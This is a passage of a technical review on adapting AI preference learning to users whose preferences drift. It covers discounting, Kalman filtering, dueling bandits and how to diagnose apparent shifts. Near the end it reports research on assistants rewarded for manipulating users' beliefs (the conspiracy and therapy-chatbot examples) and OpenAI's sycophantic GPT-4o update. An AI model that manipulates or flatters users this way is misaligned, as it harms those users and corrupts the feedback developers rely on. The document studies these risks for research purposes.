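With this γ, Son and colleagues derive a bound on the regret, which is the expected reward that the assistant loses by not being ideal for the preferences at time T. For n comparisons and a class of simple models, the regret is at most of the order of

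d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the usual bound for fixed preferences. The analysis also limits the number of comparisons per period, so n can grow only if the record gets longer. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n and the bound increases with more data. A Kalman filter's error would level off in that situation.

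The bound fails for some paths within the budget. Suppose the preference is constant until period T − 1 and then changes by the whole budget in a single jump. No comparison reflects the new preference, so no learner could know about it, yet the bound shrinks toward zero as the record grows. The error in the proof is a step that effectively spreads the drift evenly over all the periods. When the drift is even, the step is valid and the bound follows.

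### Experiments with simulated drift

The synthetic experiment had 20 comparisons in each of 100 periods. Preferences stayed constant for the first third, changed gradually over the second and stayed at their new position for the last. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 80 percent of test pairs correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window eventually reached similar accuracy, but it was more sensitive to the choice of window length. The best length was 33 periods, almost exactly the time since preferences had stopped changing.

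Son and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, on three datasets with 100 periods each:

| Simulated drift | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, from US survey opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | 0.95 | Over 60 percent accuracy, against around 55 percent for ordinary DPO |
| Sudden, from one reward model's choices to another's | 0.95 | Up to about 20 points better than ordinary DPO |
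| Sudden or gradual, from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | Varied | More than 10 points better when the change was gradual |

The largest gaps appeared when the change came late and reversed most of the labels. The share of weight on old and new labels largely explains this. If every label reverses in period 81, four-fifths of the comparisons reflect the old preference, so ordinary DPO learns that one. With γ at 0.95, the last 20 periods have 64 percent of the weight, so non-stationary DPO learns the new preference. But if the reversal came only 13 periods before the end, the old labels would still have slightly more than half of the weight, and non-stationary DPO would probably fail too. None of the change points in the experiment with two reward models was that recent.

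In the sudden version of the third experiment, Son and colleagues set γ using the known date of the change, c:

γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − c)

For a change in period 81, this gives γ = 0.76. The formula reduces the weight of every comparison from before the change to about one hundredth or less. A developer with real feedback doesn't know when preferences changed, so these results show what discounting can achieve with a well-chosen γ. The other two experiments are fairer tests because they used γ = 0.95 throughout.

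Son and colleagues also report that non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, and conclude that using it does no harm. That result probably depends on having plenty of data. In a simple average, a γ of 0.95 makes 100 equally informative periods count as about 39, which raises the standard error by 60 percent. With 10,000 comparisons, the remaining information was apparently enough, but the loss would matter more for a user who gives one rating a week.

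The language-model experiments show that ignoring the age of labels hurts performance when preferences change a lot. They don't show that exponential discounting is better than training only on recent labels, because they didn't include a sliding window. They did include a version of DPO that added the period number to each prompt, but this hardly helped.

### Tests on people

All of this drift was simulated, and real preferences rarely move from one country's opinions to another's. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues used real people, although it did not try discounting. They trained a neural Bradley–Terry model on each participant's answers from one session and used it to predict later ones. They focused on the 153 people whose repeated answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median. For these people, errors increased significantly with the number of questions since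 training when the model was trained on session 1, 3 or 4. The increase was not quite significant for session 2.

Constant noise would make predictions poor but not steadily worse, so the increase suggests real change. However, the researchers selected this group partly because its fitted models differed between sessions, and that selection may have produced some of the increase. Across all participants, the models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12). A learner with a small q would probably suit most of these participants.

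Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight when people have changed their minds, and using noise-robust training when their answers vary at random. But it is often impossible to tell which is happening from people's choices alone.

More recent methods address related problems. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adds decay over time to preference optimization for multi-turn conversations, where a user's latest request may replace an earlier one, so the changes it handles happen over minutes rather than months. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) adapts a reward model to new preferences from examples, without retraining it. It also uses response times, and proves that they can make reward parameters recoverable when choices alone can't. Its tests include real human decisions, but its theory covers adapting to new people rather than following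 one person over time.

Standard practice has changed little. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes both RLHF and DPO as optimizing against a static snapshot of preferences. *Controllable AI* (November 2026) still cites Son and colleagues' discounting method as the remedy for an outdated reward model.

### Converting a discount factor into q

The value of q that a discount factor implies is easy to calculate. With one reading per period, a discounted average has a gain of K = 1 − γ in the long run. The steady-state conditions for the Kalman filter, K = p/(p + 1) and p = K + q, then give

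q = K²/(1 − K)

For a γ of 0.95, K is 0.05 and q is 0.0025/0.95, or about 0.0026, so the typical drift in one period is about 5 percent of the typical error in one reading. If the periods are weeks, this q is close to the value of 0.002 from surveys of risk taking. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a q of 0.011, and a γ of 0.7 to a q of 0.13. The q of 0.07 in the running example corresponds to a γ of 0.77.

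When feedback consists of comparisons, the noise in each period depends on the number of comparisons. A single comparison contributes p(1 − p) units of information about the log-odds, where p is the probability of choosing the first answer. This is largest, at 0.25, when both answers are equally likely to be chosen, so the measurement variance is at least 1/0.25 = 4. For a user who picks the long answer 88 percent of the time, the variance is about 9.5. If m comparisons in one period all concern the same reward difference, their combined reading has a variance of at least 4/m.

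The table uses this minimum. The third column shows the drift implied by a γ of 0.95, measured as the typical change in the log-odds over 100 periods. The last column shows the γ that would be best if Q were 0.01, in which case the typical change over 100 periods would be 1.0.

| Comparisons per period | Measurement variance | Drift assumed by γ = 0.95 | Best γ if Q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
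| 20 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

A developer who collects more comparisons per period should therefore discount faster. With 100 comparisons a week, last week's answers already give an accurate reading, so there is little reason to rely on answers from three months ago. If the developer keeps γ at 0.95 as the number of users grows, the learner adapts too slowly.

This calculation exaggerates the effect for a large reward model. The comparisons for Llama-2-7B covered thousands of different prompts, so 100 comparisons in a period did not all measure the same preference. m should count only the comparisons that bear on one preference, such as the preference for length, and these may be far fewer than the total.

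Discounting and filtering also differ when feedback is irregular, and a filter is the better choice for users who give feedback irregularly. A filter adds the same Q to its variance every period, whereas discounting in effect raises the variance by a fixed percentage, so the two match only in the steady state. Suppose a user gives weekly ratings with R = 1, stops for a year and then returns. With q at 0.0026, the filter gives the first new rating a gain of 0.16. With γ at 0.95, the discounted average gives it a gain of 0.42, which in effect treats the year's silence as evidence of a large change in preferences.

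### Filters for comparisons

Chess federations have long had to update players' scores from game results, much as reward learners update the scores of answers from comparisons. In the Elo system, a player's score changes after each game by a constant times the gap between the result and the predicted probability of winning. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) points out that Elo follows changes in skill only as a by-product of this rule, since it has no model of how skill changes. The paper offers a family of such models that includes the random walk. The Glicko system, a successor to Elo, also tracks how uncertain each score is.

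*A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) relates Glicko to an extended Kalman filter, which approximates a curved relationship with a straight line near the current estimate so that the standard Kalman update applies. The model has a parameter for how fast skills change, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows how to derive similar rating rules from any model of game results and a model of how skill changes. A developer could derive such rules to track a user's preferences about a few features of an assistant's answers, such as length and tone.

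Neural reward models are harder to filter because the filter must store the covariance of every pair of parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this with PreferenceEKF, which restricts learning to 200 directions in the network's parameter space, usually the main directions in which the parameters moved during a short initial training run. The filter stores an estimate and a 200-by-200 covariance matrix, and uses both to decide which comparison to ask for next.

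After each answer, PreferenceEKF follows the usual Kalman steps, using the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the answer. It approximates the formula with a straight line, so the predicted probability p changes with reward at a rate of p(1 − p). When one option is a clear favorite, this rate is close to zero and the answer usually changes the reward estimate little.

PreferenceEKF includes process noise to prevent overfitting, not to model drift. Zhou and Biyik add a variance of 0.0001 in each direction after every comparison, which adds 0.006 to a starting variance of 0.07 over the 60 comparisons in their main experiments. The simulated person's reward function never changes. The researchers found that tiny values made the calculations unstable and much larger values stopped the model from learning at all, so a developer could not freely raise the added variance to represent drift. The noise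 also applies to abstract directions in a network, so it doesn't correspond simply to a change in someone's preferences.

The measurement noise variance is also constant, at 0.07. This suits their simulated person, who made roughly 5 to 15 percent of choices by mistake, but the variance for a close choice can be up to 0.25. Suppose the filter estimates that a user prefers long answers by a margin of 1, with a variance of 0.5, and the user picks a short one. The estimate falls to 0.67 if the filter uses the Bradley–Terry variance of 0.20, but to 0.20 if it uses the constant 0.07. A learner for real users should therefore calculate the noise variance for each choice from its predicted probability.

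Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. Its predictions were at least as good as those of four alternatives, and it took about 12 minutes, compared with 780 for a sampling method of similar accuracy. It saved much of this time by updating on only the latest comparison instead of retraining on all of them. The method and the alternatives all did poorly with labels from a crowd of real people, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the people. They suggest that the method could suit changing data, but they did not test this, and they are unsure whether it would work for reward models as large as a language model.

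### When errors depend on content

Many noise-robust learners assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested errors that depend on what the person is comparing. They trained simulated robots from comparisons of short movements and reversed 10 to 40 percent of the labels. In some runs they chose these labels at random. In others they reversed labels for pairs of similar movements, pairs the reward model was uncertain about, or pairs chosen by a mixture of such criteria.

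The main method tested was RIME, which compares each label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that fit the prediction and discards or reverses those that strongly contradict it. On a running task with 30 percent of labels wrong, the robot's average score was 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they were on the uncertain pairs. With 40 percent wrong, the scores were 309 and 2. Errors on uncertain pairs are hard for RIME to catch because neither label contradicts the prediction much.

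The pattern did not always hold. On a walking task with 30 percent errors, the robot scored higher with errors on uncertain pairs (498) than with random ones (363), though each score averages only five runs, which varied widely. When a small vision-language model supplied the labels for balancing a pole, it got 46 percent of them wrong, yet the robot learned far better than with the same share of random errors. Most of the model's mistakes involved images that looked alike, where a wrong label does less damage.

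Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to remove noise. RIME failed to come first in 94 percent of cases on the running task, 63 percent on the walking task and 56 percent on a task with a four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75 percent of the time, so RIME did better than that on the walking and four-legged robot tasks. The results show that RIME is unreliable when errors depend on content, but they don't show that denoising is generally useless.

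Such filtering, like deleting outlying ratings, is risky when preferences drift, and reversing labels is worse than discarding them. If a user who used to pick long answers starts to prefer short ones, a learner that reverses contradictory labels will treat votes for short answers as further evidence that the user prefers long ones.

Some content-dependent errors come from the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes cases where a model reverses its ranking of two answers after a rewording that doesn't change their meaning or people's preference between them. A learner that uses such a model's predictions to judge labels can reject a correct label because of an answer's wording.

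### Tracking an unknown number of shifts

Ideally, a learner would adapt at the best possible rate without being told how often preferences change. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) work out when this is possible. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner has N options and T rounds. In each round it shows a person two options and learns only which one they prefer. Its regret for the round is the average margin by which the current best option would beat the two it showed, where the margin is the probability of winning minus one half.

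Many changes in preference don't matter to such a learner. If a user's second and third choices swap places, the best option is the same as before. Suk and Agarwal therefore count only significant shifts. One occurs when every option, including the safest, has built up substantial regret over some stretch of time since the last shift. For a stretch of s rounds, the threshold is √(N × s). With S significant shifts, the target is a total regret of about

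√(N × (S + 1) × T)

Earlier methods that reached a similar rate needed to know the number of changes in advance, and they counted all changes, not only significant ones.

Suk and Agarwal prove that a learner can reach this target, up to logarithmic factors, if the options have a ranking in every round and the preferences meet two conditions. Suppose A ranks above B, and B above C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's margin over C to be at least as large as each of the other two margins. The stochastic triangle inequality requires it to be no larger than their sum. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies both conditions, even when its rewards change over time. Suk and Agarwal's learner runs new copies of a simpler procedure for various lengths of time, so that some copy detects when an option it had relied on becomes worse.

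The guarantee describes how regret grows over very long periods. For 10,000 rounds, its log³T factor is about 780, which makes the bound far larger than the worst regret possible in that time. The learner also chooses which options to compare, which a developer with an existing dataset can't do.

If either condition fails, no learner can reach the target in general. The proof uses three options, A, B and C, and two opposite sets of preferences. In the first set, A always beats C, while A beats B and B beats C by tiny margins. The second set reverses all these results. A coin toss in each round decides which set applies. B is never more than slightly worse than the best option, so there are no significant shifts. A and C are each the worst option half the time.

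The learner can't find out that B is the safe option. Averaged over the coin tosses, every comparison comes out either way with probability one half, just as if the person had no preferences and answered at random. If A and B swapped roles, A would be the safe option and the observations would be the same. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least T/8 in some version of this problem, so it never improves. These preferences break the triangle inequality, since A's margin over C is far larger than the sum of the two small margins. A similar example breaks strong transitivity instead.

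This is an extreme case, because the person's preferences don't persist at all. A user who wants detailed answers for work and brief ones at home might come close to it if the learner doesn't know where the user is. In that situation, recording the context would help more than improving the learner. The proof doesn't rule out tracking preferences that change only occasionally. Existing methods can handle such changes without either condition, but their regret grows with the total number of changes, and in the counterexample preferences change in about half of all rounds.

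## Finding the cause of an apparent shift

A learner that allows for drift will treat any lasting shift in feedback as a change in what people want. But a lasting shift can also come from a new rating form, a different mix of questions, or the way the developer selected the data. These causes are fairly easy to check, and the developer should rule them out in that order before changing the assistant. If the preference has changed, the right response depends on the reason for the change.

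### A changed form, scale or question

The earlier calculations for the user whose ratings of long answers fell from 7.5 to 6 assumed that nobody had changed the rating form. A developer who has no log of the form's history can check for a change by looking at ratings of other kinds of answers. If a new form lowers every rating by the same amount, the gap between long and short answers stays the same. Suppose the user's ratings of short answers also fell, from 6.5 to 5. The user still prefers long answers by a point, so the drop is no reason for the assistant to shorten them.

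This test fails if the new form affects one kind of answer more than the other, for example by asking how thorough the answer was. A better test is to leave a random group of users on the old form. If users' average ratings have a standard deviation of two points, 100 users on each form are enough to detect a one-point effect, which would be about 3.5 standard errors.

Netflix's film ratings show how hard it is to explain a shift afterward. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2010) analyzes over 100 million ratings by about 480,000 Netflix customers. In early 2004 the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. People who had been rating films since before 2003 showed the same jump, so newer customers with less demanding taste do not seem to be the cause. Koren fitted a model that separates how well films match the people who rate them from the general level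 of ratings. The match improved steadily from early 2004, probably because Netflix was recommending more suitable films. The general level also jumped once, at about the same time. Koren hypothesizes that Netflix had changed the labels on the stars, for example from "superb movie" to "loved it".

When the scale shifts, modeling the shift is better than discounting old ratings. Koren tried discounting at many rates, and predictions were best with no discounting, even though users' tastes and rating scales changed. Old ratings still contained information about lasting tastes and about which films appeal to the same people. Son and colleagues found large benefits from discounting, but they tested it in simulations where most preferences reversed.

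In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's choices fit the formula that the learner assumes by changing how they asked for feedback, without changing what people value. Their examples come from a driving game in which each move loses one point, a coin earns one and the goal earns 50. Someone comparing two short drives can judge them by the points each one earned (partial return) or by how far each fell short of the best possible moves (regret).

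Two people who assign the same values to coins, moves and the goal can make opposite choices if one judges by points earned and the other by regret. Suppose two drives start five moves from the goal and each last three moves. Drive A collects two coins but ends eight moves from the goal, while drive B collects none and ends two moves from it. A has earned −1 point and B has earned −3, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the person who counts points picks A 88 percent of the time. With the best play from then on, A leads to a final score of 41 and B to 45, so the person who judges by regret picks A only 2 percent of the time.

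Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of steering people toward one method of judging:

- Displaying each drive's partial return or regret brought choices close to the intended formula. It requires knowing the reward in advance, so it serves only as a proof of concept.
- Training people to use one of the methods also worked well. When people had to apply their training to a new task, however, their choices did not fit one of the two formulas at all, possibly because the procedure was too tiring.
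- Rewording the question had significant effects only for some formulas in some settings.

A developer who introduces such training will see choices shift, and needs to know whether people's values have shifted too. In a game the scoring rules are known, but nobody knows the true reward for a chatbot's answers. The developer can include pairs where both ways of judging favor the same option, such as pairs where one drive both collects more coins and ends nearer the goal. If only the method of judging has changed, people should choose as before on these pairs. The developer can also return a random group to the old question. If their choices revert, the change in question caused the shift. If they don't, people may have changed their values, or they may still be using the method they learned.

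### A changed mix of people or questions

An average rating can fall even if the user's preferences haven't changed. Suppose the user's liking for long answers is 8.4 on work questions and 4.8 on casual ones. If six of the first eight ratings were for work questions, their expected average is 7.5. If only one of the last three ratings was for a work question, their expected average is 6. The entire drop in the running example could come from the user asking a larger share of casual questions.

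To check whether a change in the mix of questions caused the drop in average rating, the developer compares ratings within each type of question, or recalculates both averages with the same mix of types. If the drop disappears, the model needs a separate preference for each type. Discounting old ratings would be a mistake here, because in a month with few work questions the learner would forget what the user likes at work and have to relearn it.

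When feedback comes from many people, the developer should also compare each person only with themselves, as Koren did with longtime Netflix customers. Even then, ratings can shift because people choose what they rate. Netflix ratings tend to rise with a film's age. In Koren's model, the rise comes mostly from a better match between films and viewers, rather than from older films being better or people coming to appreciate them. People may choose old films more carefully than new ones.

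### Selection of extreme answers

How the user came to the engineer's attention also matters. Suppose an alarm compares the average of each user's last three ratings with the average of the previous eight and flags any drop of at least 1.5 points. If R is 1.4 and preferences haven't changed, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.8, so about 31 of every 1,000 users will trigger the alarm by chance.

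These 31 users' ratings will drop by an average of 1.8 points. Their next three ratings will be about 1.3 points higher than the ones that triggered the alarm, because the errors that made those ratings low won't recur. But the new ratings will still be about half a point below the first eight, which can seem to confirm a small drop, because the alarm also selects users whose early ratings were too high by chance. To avoid this bias, the developer needs a baseline from ratings that the alarm didn't use.

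If some preferences really have changed, the flagged group will include both users who changed and users who didn't. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 users now like long answers 1.5 points less. The alarm will flag about 25 of them, along with 29 of the 950 who haven't changed, so the chance that a flagged user has really changed is only 46 percent.

The same effect makes a newly chosen style look worse after launch. If a developer tries ten equally good styles, gets one rating for each and adopts the highest-rated one, that rating will be about 1.8 points too high on average. Later ratings will fall by about that amount, even though users like the style as much as before.

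### Choices that seem to change preferences

For half a century, psychologists misread a similar selection effect as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. In the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated similarly, and then rate everything again. Ratings tend to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists usually attributed this to cognitive dissonance, arguing that people feel discomfort at having rejected something with attractive features and relieve it by changing their opinion of the item.

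Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the ratings can spread apart in this way even if preferences are fixed. Suppose a user's true liking for any answer is either 6 or 8, with equal probability, and each rating is one point too high or one point too low. The user gives answers A and B a 7. Each 7 could be a 6 rated too high or an 8 rated too low, so there are four equally likely cases:

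| True liking for A | True liking for B | Choice | Average second rating, chosen | Average second rating, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | A | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | B | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | Either | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | Either | 6 | 6 |
| Average of the four cases | | | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The chosen answer's rating rises by half a point and the rejected answer's rating falls by half a point, although the user likes each as much as before. This happens because the choice shows which of the first ratings was probably too low. If the user picks the better answer only 75 percent of the time when the two differ, the gap between the two rating changes is half a point instead of one.

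Choices can be misleading in the same way. In an earlier study that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating. They picked the rejected sticker 37 percent of the time. The researchers compared this with an expected 50 percent. But if a child prefers A to B, there are three possible rankings of A, B and C, and the child prefers B to C in only one of them, so the expected figure with fixed preferences and accurate choices is 33 percent.

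Chen and Risen also offered a proof that fixed preferences produce a positive spread whenever ratings are unbiased but noisy and preferences at least partly guide choices. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that this result does not hold in general. The proof assumes that a two-point gap between first ratings will still average two points the second time, but when ratings are noisy, the gap tends to shrink. In their counterexample, the spread is negative when the first ratings are two points apart. The result holds when the first ratings are equal, as in the table.

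### What the controlled studies left

Chen and Risen's experiments don't depend on the proof. They asked people to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the participants chose between the two rankings, as in the usual experiment. The control group chose only after the second ranking, so the choice could not have affected it. The table gives the average spread, in places moved:

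| Study | People | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first study, the control group's spread was 80 percent of the other group's, and the difference was not significant. In the second, participants knew they would receive the print they chose, which should create more dissonance. The control group's spread was about half the other group's, and the difference was close to significant (p = 0.06).

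Chen and Risen then reanalyzed their first study using a method common in earlier research. They dropped people in the usual condition whose choice contradicted their first ranking, but kept everyone in the control group. This produced a significant effect (p = 0.046) that the proper comparison did not support. A developer would introduce the same bias by deleting votes that contradict earlier ratings and then measuring how ratings changed.

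Later studies with suitable controls found a smaller effect than the traditional ones. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) pooled four controlled studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of traditional studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants, estimated an effect of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49), and found no sign of publication bias. Choosing probably does change preferences, but perhaps two-thirds as much as psychologists had thought.

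The effect may not apply to every kind of choice. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had people choose between paid lotteries, one of which was obviously better. They randomized whether the lottery of interest was the better or the worse one, which let them control what people chose without deceiving them. People then chose between the lottery of interest and a new one. Across eight such choices, they picked the original lottery 6.05 times on average if they had chosen it before and 6.02 times if they had rejected it. The preregistered analysis covered 586 people. However, obvious choices involve no tradeoff, so the experiment doesn't rule out that difficult choices change preferences.

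Snack choices provide some evidence that preferences change within a session. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024), 30 people stated what they would pay for 60 snacks and then made 210 choices between pairs. When a pair came up twice, people were less likely to choose the same snack again if more trials separated the two choices. Spicer and colleagues saw the same pattern with gambles, and fading memory could again be part of the reason. Zylberberg and colleagues also fitted a model in which each choice raises the value of the chosen snack and lowers that of the rejected one, and estimated an average change of $0.18. This estimate alone is weaker evidence, because such updates could also correct errors in the prices people first stated.

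Izuma and Murayama's simulations show that the selection effect is largest for close choices and barely noticeable for easy ones. Developers' data are especially vulnerable to it because they often ask users to compare answers with similar scores, where votes are the most informative. To test whether voting changes users' preferences, a developer can copy Chen and Risen's control and have a random half of users vote only after rating the answers a second time.

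### New information

If the shift remains after these checks, the user probably responds differently to long answers now. The simplest reason is that they have learned something. For example, a user who discovers that several long answers cited sources that don't exist may start rating all long answers lower. This user wants accurate answers as much as before but now believes long ones are less reliable.

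A shift caused by new information usually starts at an identifiable time and affects only the answers that the information concerns. The developer can check, for example, whether ratings fell only for answers with citations, and can ask the user what changed. To test the explanation, the developer can give the same information to a random group of other users and see whether their ratings fall too.

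If the information is correct, the learner should adapt quickly, because older ratings reflect a belief the user no longer holds. But it shouldn't respond by shortening the answers, since the user is objecting to false citations. If the information is wrong, the assistant should correct it and ask again.

### Standards that shift with experience

People can also change how they judge answers because they have seen more of them. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They studied nine practitioners using a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The practitioners graded sample outputs so that the tool could select checks that agreed with their grades. They needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret old ones. Some criteria depended on the outputs they happened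 to see, so nobody could have written a complete list at the start.

Nine people are too few to show how common this problem is, but the problem could also explain why one of the "rather than" annotators found more uses annoying in the second batch.

To detect criteria drift, the developer can have people regrade a random sample of early outputs without seeing their original grades. Random errors should change grades in both directions, while a stricter standard mostly lowers them. Suppose a user regrades 40 answers, lowering 10 grades and raising 2. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. An anchor set provides the same test, as long as people don't remember the answers.

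Regrading early outputs is a better response to criteria drift than discounting them. The outputs are still useful examples, and a person who now understands what they want can grade them again. Discounting would throw away examples of rare problems that might not appear in recent data. If standards are still changing after the second round of grading, the developer should wait before fitting a final model.

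### When the assistant changes the user

The assistant itself can also change what the user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to include this possibility. In the standard model, a system in state s takes an action a, reaches a new state and receives a reward from a fixed function R. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's action affects both the next state and the next θ:

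T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. θ also changes in the local-level model, but in random steps that the assistant can't influence. Here the assistant can cause θ to change, and the developer must decide which version of the person should judge each action.

One option is to let the person judge each action as they are at the time. The system then maximizes the real-time reward:

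Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks effectively do this, because each click reflects the user's current state. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He initially hates them, so the first one earns −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at 100. Showing them for H rounds therefore earns 100 × (H − 2) in total. If doing nothing earns zero, the system maximizes its reward by converting Bob whenever H is greater than 2.

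A system can also gain by changing a user's taste in answer length. Suppose the user's satisfaction with the assistant's long answers is 7 a week. Satisfaction with short answers would be only 4 a week for the first two weeks, then 8 once the user got used to them. Over H weeks, long answers total 7H and short ones 8H − 8, so a system with a horizon of more than eight weeks does better by changing the user's taste. A shorter horizon removes the incentive in this example, but Carroll and colleagues find that shortening horizons is an imperfect safeguard because it can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

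Another option is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, θ₀:

Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Under one interpretation, a developer does this by fitting a reward model once and then training on it. This can reward the system for preventing the user's preferences from changing, even though it may seem to remove any reason to influence the user. If Bob believes in conspiracy theories at the start, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep him a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a reward model from a user who endorses unhealthy thought patterns, and then encourages those patterns even though the user might have come to question them.

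These examples use invented reward values to show what an objective rewards. A system trained on that objective won't necessarily discover the influence that would earn it more reward. The developer can test for influence in practice by assigning answer styles at random. If users who received short answers come to like them more than other users do, the assistant caused the change.

### Earlier, current or later preferences

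Proving that the assistant caused a change doesn't settle whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman named Alice who asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

Following Alice's earlier preference respects a commitment she made for exactly this situation, but it lets her past self overrule her present one indefinitely. Her autonomy is a reason to follow her current preference instead, though doing so rewards an assistant for soothing her health concerns until she stops caring. Her later preferences might reflect more experience, and she might sincerely approve of how she has changed. But the assistant's influence could have produced that approval, and the earlier Alice might have been horrified by the change.

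Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best under every θ that the person could reach. They show that the mathematics alone can't always resolve the ambiguity, because the same rewards and transitions as in Bob's example can describe influence that seems desirable if the story is changed. They compare eight possible objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either permits harmful influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behavior. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

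Following a user's current preferences about answer length is usually fine, because the stakes are low and the user can easily ask for something else. The choice matters more when the assistant affects someone's health, beliefs or dependence on it, so a person should review those cases.

### Short-term approval and lasting wants

Users' feedback can also favor something they don't want in the long run, even when their preferences haven't changed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Small-scale tests with users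 had looked positive, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of its launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

A learner that saw only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could conclude that users had started to want more agreement. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating given right after a flattering answer partly measures how pleasant the answer was to read, so collecting more such ratings would not correct the bias.

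Developers can look for this problem by asking some users to rate the same answer again a few days later, once they have acted on its advice. Random errors would raise some ratings and lower others with no consistent pattern. If ratings consistently fall for flattering answers and rise for blunt ones, the immediate ratings are a biased measure of what users want. The developer should then train on the delayed ratings as well, even though they are slower and more expensive to collect.

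### Deciding what to do

Before the cause is clear, the developer can compare the expected costs of acting and waiting. The assistant should switch to short answers only if the probability of a real change is greater than

cost of switching wrongly / (cost of switching wrongly + cost of missing a change)

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 50 percent. If switching wrongly is three times as costly, it is 75 percent.

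Suppose the alarm flagged the user in the running example, so the probability of a real change is 46 percent. The wrong answer length causes one unit of annoyance a week, and any mistake lasts eight weeks. The expected annoyance is then 3.7 units for keeping long answers and 4.3 for switching. Asking the user directly might cause half a unit and give the right answer 90 percent of the time, for an expected total of 1.3. Asking is therefore the best option unless the question itself causes more than about 2.9 units of annoyance.

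If the developer would rather not ask directly, six new ratings would have a standard error of about half a point, enough to distinguish a level of 7 from a level of 6 at roughly two standard errors. The table lists what to do for this user after each finding:

| Finding | What to do | Costlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Users left on the old form still rate long answers as before | Keep long answers, and refit with a separate constant for the new form | Acting on noise, because the form affects every user |
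| Ratings are steady within work questions and within casual ones | Refit with a separate preference for each type of question | Acting on the average, which would spoil answers at work |
| An alarm flagged the user, and there are no new ratings yet | Ask again, and use a baseline that the alarm didn't use | Neither, as long as asking is cheap |
| New ratings return to about 7 or higher | Keep long answers | Acting on noise |
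| New ratings stay near 6 while those of short answers hold steady or rise | Discount the older ratings and shorten the answers | Missing the change, which would annoy the user for months |
| The user has learned that long answers contain false citations | Fix the citations, then ask again about length | Shortening the answers and leaving the errors in them |
| The user regrades old answers more strictly | Refit on the new grades once they settle | Discounting, which discards useful examples |
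| Immediate and delayed ratings disagree | Ask again after a delay, and refit with both kinds of rating | Acting on immediate approval |
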